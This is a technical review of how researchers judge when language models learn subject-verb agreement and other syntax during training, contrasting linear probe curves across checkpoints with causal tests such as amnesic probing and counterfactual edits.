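# Decodable and used syntactic information in language models during training

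## Probe curves and what it means for a model to use syntax

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next. Its developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its numerical weights slightly after each batch. Its output becomes mostly grammatical early in training, although nobody gives it rules of grammar. To find out when this happens, researchers study checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular training steps. For each checkpoint, they often train a probe, a small classifier that uses the frozen model's internal states to predict a property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Plotting the probe's score against the checkpoint gives a probe curve, and writers often treat the curve's rise as the moment the model learned a piece of syntax.

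English requires "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". If a probe recovers the plural number of "keys" almost perfectly at an early checkpoint, that information may be why the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". However, the probe would get the same score if the information were in the network but didn't influence the model's choice of verb.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in Pythia-410M, a public model with about 410 million parameters, over its 143,000 training steps. The score of a probe for grammatical number rose fastest near step 297, while the model's own accuracy on agreement rose fastest near step 1,414. The two measurements used different sets of sentences, so some of the gap may be an artefact. Still, dating the learning of agreement by the probe would place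 it about a thousand steps earlier than dating it by the model's own accuracy.

### Internal states and linear probes

The models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. Each layer in a stack reads these vectors and adds the result of its computation back to them. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, it is 1,024 numbers long and passes through 24 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. If "are" has a logit 3 higher than "is", the model gives "are" about 20 times the probability.

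The model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", the last word of the input so far. For the number of "keys" to matter there, components called attention heads have to carry it across from an earlier position in some layer. What a probe's score shows therefore depends on the probe's position. A high score at "keys" may show little more than that the state still identifies the word, while a high score at "cabinet" shows that number information has reached the position where the model predicts the verb. Neither score shows that the model uses this information.

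A linear probe for number has the form

p(plural | h) = σ(θ · h + b),

where h is the state, θ a list of weights as long as h, b an offset, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit θ and b on labelled examples and score the probe on others. Geometrically, the probe looks for a flat boundary with the singular states on one side and the plural states on the other. Many researchers prefer such a simple classifier because a more flexible one may work the property out for itself, a worry that control tasks, with their random but consistent labels, help to measure.

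A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. On the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, always giving the more common answer is right 66.9% of the time, and a classifier that sees only the last word before the verb is right 84.7% of the time. The classifier presumably does this well because the nouns between subject and verb in these sentences always had the opposite number from the subject. The probe reached 93% after roughly 1,000 steps, which is 43 points above chance but about eight points above the last-word classifier.

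### Agreement, attractors and minimal pairs

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) made subject-verb agreement the standard test case, and is the source of the example about the keys and the cabinet. The verb agrees with the head of the subject, and any number of words can stand between them, so a model that looks back over a fixed number of words will sometimes fail. Nouns in between that have the opposite number from the subject, like "cabinet", are called agreement attractors. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will get the verb wrong when that noun is an attractor.

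Most sentences contain no attractor, meaning a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. Linzen and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict whether the coming verb in Wikipedia sentences would be singular or plural. A version that saw only the common nouns erred in 4.2% of cases, compared with 0.83% for the full network. When the last intervening noun was an attractor, the noun-only version erred 46.4% of the time and the full network about 6%. A model can therefore score well on ordinary text while using very little syntax, so most of the evidence about whether it uses syntax comes from sentences with attractors.

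Researchers also build minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the property under study, such as sentences beginning "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) count a pair as correct only if the model favours "is" after the first and "are" after the second. Up to step 512, none of their eleven Pythia models reached 2% on this measure, because they favoured the singular verb whatever the subject. Scoring each sentence separately would have given about 50%.

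### The public checkpoint suites

Such experiments require developers to save and publish intermediate weights. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on text in a known, constant order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling to 512, and then at every 1,000th step.

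The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are larger and more recent. *OLMo* (2024) announced more than 500 intermediate checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, with tools for reconstructing the order of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) extended the practice to every stage of training. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, 25 times with different random starting weights and data orders. Five of those runs have 28 extra checkpoints each, saved every 20,000 steps up to 200,000 and every 100,000 after that. With repeated runs, a researcher can check whether a curve is typical of the training procedure or specific to one run.

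Checkpoint spacing limits what probe curves can show. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) measured probes on an early-training release of OLMo 2 that has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. Those steps cover about 76 billion tokens, or about 2.1 million per step, which is almost the same as Pythia. If OLMo 2 develops at anything like the pace of Pythia-410M, the steepest rise in its number probe's accuracy happens before the first trained checkpoint. Pythia has a similar gap. Across ten training runs of the 410M model, Yao and colleagues found that median agreement accuracy rose from under 2% at step 512 to 96.9% at step 2,000, and the suite saves only one checkpoint between those steps.

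### Decodable and used

A property is *decodable* at a checkpoint when a linear probe recovers it from the model's internal states, above a stated baseline, on data the probe was not trained on. The model *uses* the property when changing the information about it inside the model changes the output in the way the property predicts. For grammatical number, erasing the information should pull the preference for "are" over "is" towards zero, and replacing plural with singular should reverse it. An edit that makes the model worse at predicting every word is not evidence of use. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape et al., 2022) applies a looser criterion, which requires only that the later layers' output respond at all to the part of the state that holds the information.

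The *onset* of either measure is the first checkpoint at which it exceeds its control by a margin the experimenter fixed in advance. Published onset dates often use other rules. Wang and colleagues find the interval with the steepest rise and report its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Their 1,414 is the midpoint between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000, so the steepest rise can be placed only somewhere between those two.

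Information can be decodable from a model without the model using it, because the researcher chooses θ after training, with labels the model never had, and the model's later layers play no part in the choice. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out this disconnect and adds that probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. Number information can also be present for reasons other than predicting the next verb, since the word "keys" is itself part of the input and its number also helps to predict a later "they". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still classes probe accuracy as correlational evidence.

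Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that a model can use a property only if that property is extractable, since later layers cannot recover information that a state has lost. This implies that some classifier of unlimited flexibility could extract any property the model uses, but it does not guarantee that a linear classifier could.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found both mismatches between decodability and use by comparing layers of a single model, not checkpoints. It studied a property outside syntax, how expert the model's conversation partner seems to be. A probe decoded this property best at layer 8, where editing it had no effect on the output. Edits began to affect the output near layer 36, and a probe could decode little from the layers where they did.

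### A worked example

The gap is easy to calculate in an invented model whose state before the verb is a single number h. After a plural subject, h equals a plus noise, and after a singular subject it equals −a plus noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's verb preference, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", is w times h. So a measures how strongly the state encodes grammatical number, and w measures how strongly the later layers respond to the state.

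The best possible probe predicts "plural" whenever h is above zero, and its accuracy is Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Erasing the number signal removes the a or −a from h but leaves the noise, so the verb preference shifts by w times a.

| Checkpoint | a | w | Probe accuracy | Shift in verb preference after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 54% | 0 logits |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 0 logits |
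| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 98% | 3 logits |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, probe accuracy rises 44 points, but the model's choice of verbs does not change. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the model begins to prefer the verb form that agrees, while probe accuracy stays flat. With margins of, say, ten points for the probe and half a logit for erasure, decodability begins at checkpoint 2 and use begins at checkpoint 3. Refining the probe would not close this gap, because its accuracy depends only on a, not on w.

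However, this lag results from the numbers chosen. If w had been 1.5 from the start and a had grown afterwards, both measures would have risen together at checkpoint 2. Experiments are needed to determine which order real models follow.

In the reverse case, a model uses grammatical number but a linear probe can't detect it. For example, a state could have two values, x and y, each either 1 or −1, with the same sign after a plural subject and opposite signs after a singular one. If the model's preference for "are" over "is" is 3xy logits, it always chooses the verb that agrees with the subject. Copying in the state from the other sentence of a minimal pair turns a 3-logit preference for "are" into a 3-logit preference for "is", so the model uses number by the definition above. But the singular and plural states have the same average, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way, by logistic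 regression, has weights of zero and does no better than chance. Even the best flat boundary classifies only three of the four sign combinations correctly.

If further training then rearranged the same information into a single number, like h above, the probe curve would rise sharply at that checkpoint, and a reader would mistake the change of format for the model learning agreement. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara therefore allow that a probe may fail because the information is stored nonlinearly or because it is absent.

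Redundancy can also hide a model's use of syntax. Tucker and colleagues describe a state that holds the same syntactic information twice, with the probe relying on one copy and the model on the other. An edit guided by the probe then changes only the probe's copy, so the output stays the same and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use syntax. Tucker and colleagues found signs of such duplication in BERT, where either half of a word's vector held almost as much information about the word's depth in the parse tree as the whole vector did.

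### Three positions

Some researchers interpret a rising probe curve as the model learning syntax, because they think a simple classifier can find only what training has made available. Others require an intervention before they say that the model uses syntax. One such intervention is amnesic probing, which erases a syntactic property from the model's internal states and measures how its predictions change. A third group, including Yao and colleagues, starts from the model's output, finds the part of the network that the predicted verb depends on, and tracks that part across checkpoints.

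They divide on four points:

1. whether a rising curve reflects a change in the model or the probe's own capacity to learn;
2. whether information becomes decodable before it has any causal effect;
3. whether reliance on syntax begins at one moment, or at different times for different constructions and components;
4. whether an intervention on an early checkpoint, when the model can barely do the task, is itself good evidence.

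## The case for reading a probe curve as the learning of syntax

Researchers who read a rising probe curve as the learning of syntax rely on the linear probe being too simple to work out much grammar by itself. Suppose a part-of-speech probe does poorly on the checkpoint at step 1,000, and a probe of the same design, fitted to the same labelled sentences, does well at step 10,000. Only the model's weights differ, so training must have made parts of speech easier to decode from the model's hidden states. It seems fair to say that the model has learned parts of speech.

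Linear probes are also convenient because they take little compute, work for any property that linguists have labelled in a corpus, and give a score even for checkpoints that can't yet produce a sentence.

### The first curves

The practice grew out of work on an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and examined it after each of 50 passes through the data. Their main curves come from comparing the language model with separately trained taggers, not from probes. The taggers are small networks that predict the next word's tag instead of the next word. SVCCA measures how closely the two networks' states resemble each other. It keeps the directions that hold 99% of the variance in each network's states, then finds pairs of directions, one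 from each network, whose values rise and fall together over a test text. Its theoretical maximum is 1, but two language models that differed only in their starting weights reached about 0.64. In the recurrent layers, similarity was highest for part-of-speech taggers and lowest for topic, which also took longest to settle. Saphra and Lopez concluded that "part-of-speech is learned earlier than topic".

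Saphra and Lopez also tried ordinary probes, classifiers with one nonlinear layer. Those curves stayed nearly flat even though the model's states and its accuracy were changing, and they judged such classifiers "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". The curves may be flat partly because the first measurement came after a full pass through the data, or about 160,000 updates at 1,400 tokens per update. If parts of speech became decodable during that pass, every measurement would fall on the plateau.

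Later studies of transformers found probe curves that rise. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers share one set of weights, for a million steps and fitted linear probes along the way. Scores on two syntactic tasks, tagging parts of speech and labelling constituents such as noun phrases, climbed steeply over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. The score for semantic roles, roughly who did what to whom, peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly. Chiang, Huang and Lee conclude that the model "acquires semantic and syntactic knowledge simultaneously at the early pretraining stage". BERT and a third model, ELECTRA, showed similar trends.

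Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, trained linear probes on about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, saved over a million updates. Each probe read a weighted mix of all the layers, with weights fitted during probe training. The tasks included tagging parts of speech, dividing sentences into phrases, and deciding whether a syntactic relation links two words and which one. Averaged over these tasks, 97% of the total improvement came within the first 20% of training. Factual and commonsense tests mostly needed more than half of training to get that far. The linguistic tasks still came first when Liu and colleagues retrained the model on encyclopedia articles, news or stories alone, and they wrote that "linguistic knowledge is acquired fast, stably, and robustly across domains". But they define "knowledge" as structured, easy-to-extract information, so a rising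 linear probe curve almost automatically counts as the acquisition of knowledge, whether or not the model uses it.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed curves, based on five of the MultiBERTs runs. Many probe scores were already close to their final values at step 20,000, the first trained checkpoint in that release, so the researchers trained again from the same five sets of starting weights and saved 29 checkpoints from the early steps. They fitted 2,610 linear probes for nine tasks. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part-of-speech tagging passed 90% of its final score in that period, and step 10,000 is only 0.5% of full training, or 133 million tokens. Probes for syntactic dependencies (which word depends on which, and how) gained most in the same period but kept improving until about step 100,000, and relations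 between clauses were among the last to level off.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength, which is the total number of bits needed to describe the probe and to transmit the labels with its help. A shorter code means the states represent the property more consistently. For parts of speech, the code kept shrinking after the score had flattened. The directions the probes found also kept changing, by around 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next during the steep part of the curve and by 5 to 20 degrees at the end of training. Runs with different starting weights had nearly the same score curves but represented the property differently, with directions more than 80 degrees apart, which is close to unrelated.

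"Subspace Chronicles" says in its abstract that "syntactic knowledge is acquired rapidly". But its limitations section calls the study "correlatory" and recommends that anyone interested in a particular task check it with targeted interventions. Saphra and Lopez had already noted that networks can represent information without using it. Their example was translation systems that produced the wrong tense even though a classifier could find the right one in their states.

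### Larger models and adapters

Public checkpoint suites let researchers apply the method to models that predict the next word. In *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, Gjinika, Arici and colleagues (2024) ran probes over the checkpoints of three Pythia models, the largest with 410M parameters. The probe, a network with two hidden layers, had to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in four tasks, one of which included agreement errors, and recognise humorous sentences in a fifth. They describe the resulting curves as showing "how quickly a property is learned".

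Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's lexeme ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense for "walked"). They also probed intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Inflection was highly decodable at the earliest checkpoints they examined, and accuracy improved only slightly after that. Lexeme accuracy was highest early and tended to decline as training went on.

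Li and Subramani then tried steering, but as they acknowledge in their limitations section, they measured its effect on their own linear classifier and not on the language model's output. For a pair of categories such as "-ed" and "-ing", they subtracted the average "-ed" state from the average "-ing" state to get a vector v, then added λv to the state of a word like "jumped", with λ setting the strength. Moderate strengths were enough to change the classifier's prediction in most models. If the classifier reads the layer that the edit changes, success is close to guaranteed. A working linear classifier scores the average "-ing" state higher for "-ing" than the average "-ed" state, so adding v pushes its prediction towards "-ing", and a large enough λ will flip it. The experiment therefore confirms that inflection is decodable along v, but it doesn't test whether the language model uses that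 information.

A newer approach trains the model itself to parse. In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune each of 24 OLMo-2 checkpoints to write out the syntactic analysis of sentences in 33 languages as tables. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and trains an adapter, made of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

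The adapted checkpoints began producing stable, well-formed tables within the first 1,000 to 2,000 pretraining steps. In 29 of the 33 languages, more than 80% of words received both the right head (the word they depend on) and the right relation label, although OLMo-2's training text is mostly English. Indirect objects ("her" in "gave her a book") and clauses that serve as subjects ("what he said" in "what he said surprised us") came late and stayed unstable in many languages.

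Unlike the probes discussed so far, the adapter changes the computation inside the layers, so its score shows how readily a checkpoint can be taught to parse. A defender of probe curves can count this change as an advantage, since the model's own layers have to read the information. But the adapter also learns from the parsed sentences it trains on. A high score in a language that OLMo-2 rarely saw could reflect syntax carried over from English or syntax learned during fine-tuning. An adapter trained the same way on the step-0 weights would give a floor for comparison.

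### Availability to the later layers

One argument for moving from "a probe can read it" to "the model has it" is based on how transformers are built. Each attention head starts by multiplying the residual-stream vector h by weight matrices, and each feed-forward neuron computes f(w · h + b) at each position, for some fixed function f. A linear probe computes θ · h + b. Apart from a rescaling step before each layer, a neuron whose weights w pointed along θ would get the same reading as the probe. On this view, the rest of the network can pick up a linearly decodable property in a single step.

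Liu and colleagues give another reason to prefer this to a purely informational view. A model's states are a fixed function of the input, so they cannot hold more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence does. A probe of unlimited power would find about as much syntactic information in an untrained network as in a trained one, provided that the untrained network's states still differed between sentences. Liu and colleagues saw something close to this in a pilot study, where nonlinear probes scored far higher than linear ones even on a randomly initialised RoBERTa, in some cases almost as high as they ever did. Training can change how the information is laid out, which affects how well a linear probe can decode it.

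The argument is about what a later neuron could read, but it doesn't show that any neuron's weights actually point along θ. At the second checkpoint of the worked example, the probe is 98% accurate while w is zero. A state of 1,024 numbers can contain many directions that no later layer reads.

Later layers can also read information nonlinearly. In the earlier example, a linear probe can't decode a property stored as the product of x and y, each 1 or −1. But xy equals |x + y| − 1, and two feed-forward neurons can compute |x + y|, one responding when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative. Linear decodability is a reasonable guess at what the model can easily use, but the model may also use information that a linear probe can't decode.

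The argument would fail for agreement if, at a checkpoint where the model already chooses the right verb, an edit reversed the probe's prediction at the position before the verb without changing the model's preference between "is" and "are". This kind of mismatch has been found between the layers of one trained model, for a non-syntactic property. One such result wouldn't settle the question, though, because the edit might have missed other copies of the information.

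### Scores above an untrained model

Another argument uses the probe on the untrained model as a control. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on untrained models already exceeded 60% on parts of speech, presumably because random vectors still identify words and the probe can memorise which tag goes with which word. They therefore credit training only with the improvement over the step-0 probe. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since the probe design and labelled data stay the same and only the model's weights differ systematically between checkpoints.

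The early rise also appears without a trained classifier. *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (2025) introduces an index of how consistently individual neurons or layers separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Specialisation measured this way emerges early and converges after about 16 million tokens.

The subtraction can't establish that training added syntax, because training also improves how the states represent individual words, and many words have only one likely part of speech. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) includes a model that could not have learned anything about word order or about which words occur together. On a dependency-parsing probe, it scored slightly better than another model in the comparison, with standard deviations that overlapped widely. Its score could not have come from knowledge of how English words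 combine. The probe may have predicted parses partly from the words themselves, since a determiner usually depends on a nearby noun.

Li and Subramani's checkpoint results also show that the choice of baseline matters. Inflection accuracy barely improved during training, but selectivity, which is that accuracy minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels, rose quickly over the first few checkpoints. Most of that rise must therefore have come from falling accuracy on the random labels.

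Refuting the argument outright would require training a model on text with the syntax removed, probing it throughout training, and finding the same early rise. A much smaller rise would strengthen the argument, because the difference between the two curves would isolate what depends on syntax. The experiment with the word-order-blind model comes close to this test, but it compares finished models, not probe curves over training.

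### Training pressure

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights only in directions that reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts words. It therefore seems unlikely to produce a representation of grammatical number that nothing in the model uses. Saphra and Lopez make a mild version of this argument, suggesting that encoding parts of speech is a natural first way for a model to make good predictions.

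This argument is better than it first looks, and the worked example shows why. There, the signal a in the state and the weight w that reads it jointly produce the verb preference. Leave out the noise, so that the loss L depends only on the product wa. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the two change at the rates

da/dt = −L′(wa) · w  and  dw/dt = −L′(wa) · a.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2w makes their right-hand sides equal, so a² − w² stays constant. It starts at 0.01 when a = 0.1 and w = 0, so w must be about 2 by the time a reaches 2. If choosing the verb were the only reason to represent number, the signal and its use would grow together, and the second checkpoint in the example, which has a strong signal that nothing uses, could not arise.

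In a real model, other predictions, such as predicting a later "they", also push *a* upwards, whether or not the weight for verbs has grown. So training pressure gives good reason to think that a feature that grew during training affects some prediction, but much weaker reason to think that it affects the choice between "is" and "are".

Some published curves also count against the idea that decodability tracks what the loss rewards, because if it did, probe scores should not fall while prediction improves. Chiang and colleagues found that semantic-role scores declined slightly over most of ALBERT's training, and they suggest that information in particular layers was "dwindling" as the model got better at its training objective. Li and Subramani's lexeme scores behaved similarly. The model may still represent this information in a form that a linear probe handles badly, but even then, probe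 scores can fail to track what the loss rewards.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports the kind of event the argument predicts. In masked language models such as BERT, individual attention heads abruptly come to focus on particular syntactic relations during a brief window in which the loss also drops steeply. Further linguistic abilities follow only later.

Two findings would count heavily against the argument. The first is that a property becomes more decodable during training even though it never helps to predict any word in the training text. The second is that erasing a decodable syntactic property leaves the model's predictions of every word as good as before.

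### Shared timing

Defenders of probe curves can also point to the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair than to the ungrammatical one. This test uses no probe, so agreement between the two methods strengthens both. For subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement and irregular verb forms, BLiMP scores reached 97% of their maximum about as early as probe scores did, or earlier. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a similar match with fine-tuning, in which all of the model's weights are trained further on a task. For most tasks, the gains from more pretraining were largest between steps 1,000 and 20,000, close to where the probe curves are steepest.

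But almost everything about a language model improves early in training, so two early rises are weak evidence that one explains the other. The time scale is also coarse. Over all of BLiMP, Liu and colleagues' model reached the 97% mark after 36% of training and the probes after 20%, a difference of 160,000 steps, and some constructions came later than others. After the first 12,800 steps, their checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart. In Pythia-410M, the probe's steepest rise and the model's are roughly a thousand steps apart, which is less than 1% of training, and both count as early by the standards of any of these papers.

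Chiang and colleagues' ALBERT results show that two learning curves can have a similar shape but different timing. They measured how well the model's final states allow it to reconstruct a word it has been shown, and how well it predicts a word hidden from it. Both abilities developed in a similar order, with function words such as determiners and prepositions first and proper nouns last, but prediction improved much more slowly and stayed less accurate.

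A more demanding version of the argument would compare individual constructions. If a probe curve marks the learning of syntax, the model's own predictions should also be late to handle the constructions that probes find late. Matsuda and Asahara's results make this testable, because indirect objects and clausal subjects lag in their parsing scores. If the same checkpoints preferred grammatical sentences with clausal subjects before the adapter could label those subjects, or still got such sentences wrong long afterwards, the shared timing would look like a side effect of nearly everything rising early in training.

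## The case for requiring an intervention before speaking of use

Researchers who require an intervention accept that a probe curve shows when a property becomes easy to decode, but they reject the inference that the model has begun to use it. Nearly all their evidence comes from fully trained models, so applying it to checkpoints from earlier in training requires an additional inference.

### Properties that a task does not need

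One way to separate decodability from use is to train a model on a task in which a property is useless and then probe for the property anyway. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the roughly 393,000 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset, they kept only the 102,000 or so in which both sentences had a singular subject. Tracking the subject's number doesn't help a model on these pairs, because the number never changes. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equally large sample of all the pairs. They repeated the procedure for the tense of the main verb and the number of the object.

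The two models encoded the property almost equally well. In an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, a probe identified the subject's number 78.8% of the time when the LSTM's training data contained only singular subjects, and 79.5% of the time when it contained both singular and plural ones. The corresponding figures for tense were 82.8% and 82.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The probe could not have memorised which words are plural, because the key words in its test sentences never occurred in its training sentences.

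Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on how words occur together in text. When Ravichander and her co-authors started from random vectors instead, accuracy on subject number fell to about 69%, but it was still the same whether or not the task needed subject number.

The filtering was imperfect. An automatic parser chose the sentences, and its labels for subject number matched those of the probing benchmark only 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained. Plural nouns also appeared elsewhere in the sentences. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built an artificial task that avoided both problems. The model read two strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and decided whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings.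 The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units solved the task just as well and gave lower probe accuracy, which suggests that a network with more capacity than the task requires keeps incidental information about its input.

Language models have a different objective from these classifiers. Subject number was useless to the classifiers, but it is never useless to language models because it helps them predict verbs, pronouns and determiners. Only a narrower result carries over, which is that a network can hold a property in decodable form although none of its outputs depend on it. The argument from training pressure survives this largely intact, because it concerns signals that grow during training, whereas subject number was already in the classifiers' input and the network only had to fail to discard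 it.

### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property to predict words, its predictions should get worse when the property is gone from its states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. To erase the property they used iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per label.
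2. Multiply every state by P = I − W⁺W, where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common label.

The projection works because WP = W − WW⁺W = 0, so the old classifier's weights map every projected state to zero. If W is a single direction w of length 1, P simplifies to I − wwᵀ, which subtracts the part of the state that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged.

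One round of projection is rarely enough. In an invented example, a state has three entries. The first two both average 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, with noise of variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The third is unrelated to grammatical number. The best linear classifier gives the first entry four times the weight of the second and is right about 87% of the time. After the projection removes the classifier's direction, a new classifier is still right about 65% of the time, because the singular and plural averages also differ along the direction (1, −4, 0). A second round removes that direction too, which leaves only the third entry and erases anything else the first two encoded.

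Erasing a property from BERT can remove far more directions. Its states have 768 dimensions, and erasing fine-grained parts of speech, a set of 45 labels, removed 675 directions. Elazar and his co-authors therefore ran two controls to test whether a drop in accuracy came from losing the property or from general damage. One removes the same number of random directions. The other attaches a short vector for the correct label to each projected state and retrains only the final word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers with the label restored, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

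They applied the erasure to BERT's last layer and had the model predict the word from what remained. The table shows the results for hidden words, which BERT learned to predict in training. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal | After giving the label back |
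|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| Start of phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

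Coarse parts of speech give the clearest evidence of use. Erasing them lowered word accuracy by 24 points, while removing 240 random directions lowered it by about two. A probe recovers the start of a phrase 26 points above the baseline, yet erasing that information lowered word accuracy by less than one point. The result for dependency labels is uninformative because random removal did exactly as much damage as the erasure. The 820 directions removed outnumber the state's dimensions, presumably because directions from different rounds overlap, and almost nothing can have been left in either case.

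Giving the label back is a weaker control than it looks because it gives BERT the part of speech of the hidden word, which the model would otherwise have to infer from context. This is probably why accuracy for coarse parts of speech rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57%. The extra information could also hide unrelated damage.

The pattern of errors is better evidence, because it is what we would expect if BERT had lost information about parts of speech. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200.

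Elazar and colleagues also compared probe accuracy with the effect of erasure across the six properties, this time with the words visible to BERT. The rank correlation was 0.085 (p = 0.87), and they concluded that probing performance is unrelated to a property's importance for the task. Six properties are too few to support that general a claim, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Sorting the properties by the number of directions removed also gives exactly the same order as sorting them by the damage from erasure, whether the words are visible or hidden. The researchers warn against using the effects to rank properties by importance. The case against inferring use from a probe score therefore rests on results for individual properties, above all phrase boundaries.

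Even that result applies only to the last layer. Elazar and his co-authors suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier and no longer needs them at the end. When they erased the boundaries at each layer in turn, erasing them from the middle layers did the most harm to the prediction of hidden words, although the losses were small. Erasing coarse parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but a probe could recover them accurately only towards the last layers. Linear projection also leaves any nonlinear trace of a property in place, so the model may still use a property whose erasure has no effect.

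### Changing the property instead of erasing it

Erasure is a coarse test because many kinds of damage make predictions worse. A counterfactual edit allows a more specific prediction, because grammar determines how the output should change. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*, introduced one such edit, AlterRep, and tested it on sentences like "The skater the officers love is happy". The verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it stands outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT's state wrongly encoded the verb as inside the clause, the verb should agree with "officers", and BERT should shift towards "are". The researchers therefore alter the verb's encoded position relative to the clause and measure the effect on its predicted number.

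They begin with eight rounds of nullspace projection, training classifiers to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. This gives eight directions w₁ to w₈, all at right angles to each other. Any state h can then be split into eight components along these directions and a remainder. The "inside" edit replaces each coordinate wᵢ · h with α|wᵢ · h|, and the "outside" edit replaces it with −α|wᵢ · h|. Both leave the remainder unchanged. With α = 1, the edit can change only the signs of the coordinates, not their sizes. They use α = 4, so a coordinate of −1.5 becomes 6 in the "inside" edit and −6 in the "outside" edit. All eight classifiers then assign the new label, whatever the original was. They put the edited state back at the position of the hidden verb, in one layer at a time, and run the remaining layers as usual.

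The researchers trained the classifiers on sentences containing only past-tense verbs, which look the same in the singular and the plural, so the eight directions were unlikely to encode number directly. They measured error as the probability of the wrong verb divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are". When the noun inside the clause was an attractor, BERT's average error probability was 8%.

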